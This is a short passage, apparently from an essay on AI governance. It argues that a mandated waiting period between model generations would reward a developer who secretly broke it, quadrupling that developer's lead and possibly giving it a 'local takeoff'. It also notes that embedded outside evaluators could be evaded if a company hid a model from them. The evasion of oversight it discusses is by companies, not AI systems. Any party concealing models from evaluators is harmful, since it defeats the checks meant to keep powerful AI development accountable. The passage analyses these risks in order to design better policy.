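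A waiting period would also reward anyone who secretly broke the rule. With the numbers in the table, a developer that skipped a 60-day wait would double its capability three times in 90 days while its rivals doubled theirs once, quadrupling its lead. The rule could therefore give a dishonest developer a local takeoff, even though it keeps honest ones close together. Amodei's plan also calls for outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. They could check which models were doing the company's research, unless the company hid a model from them.
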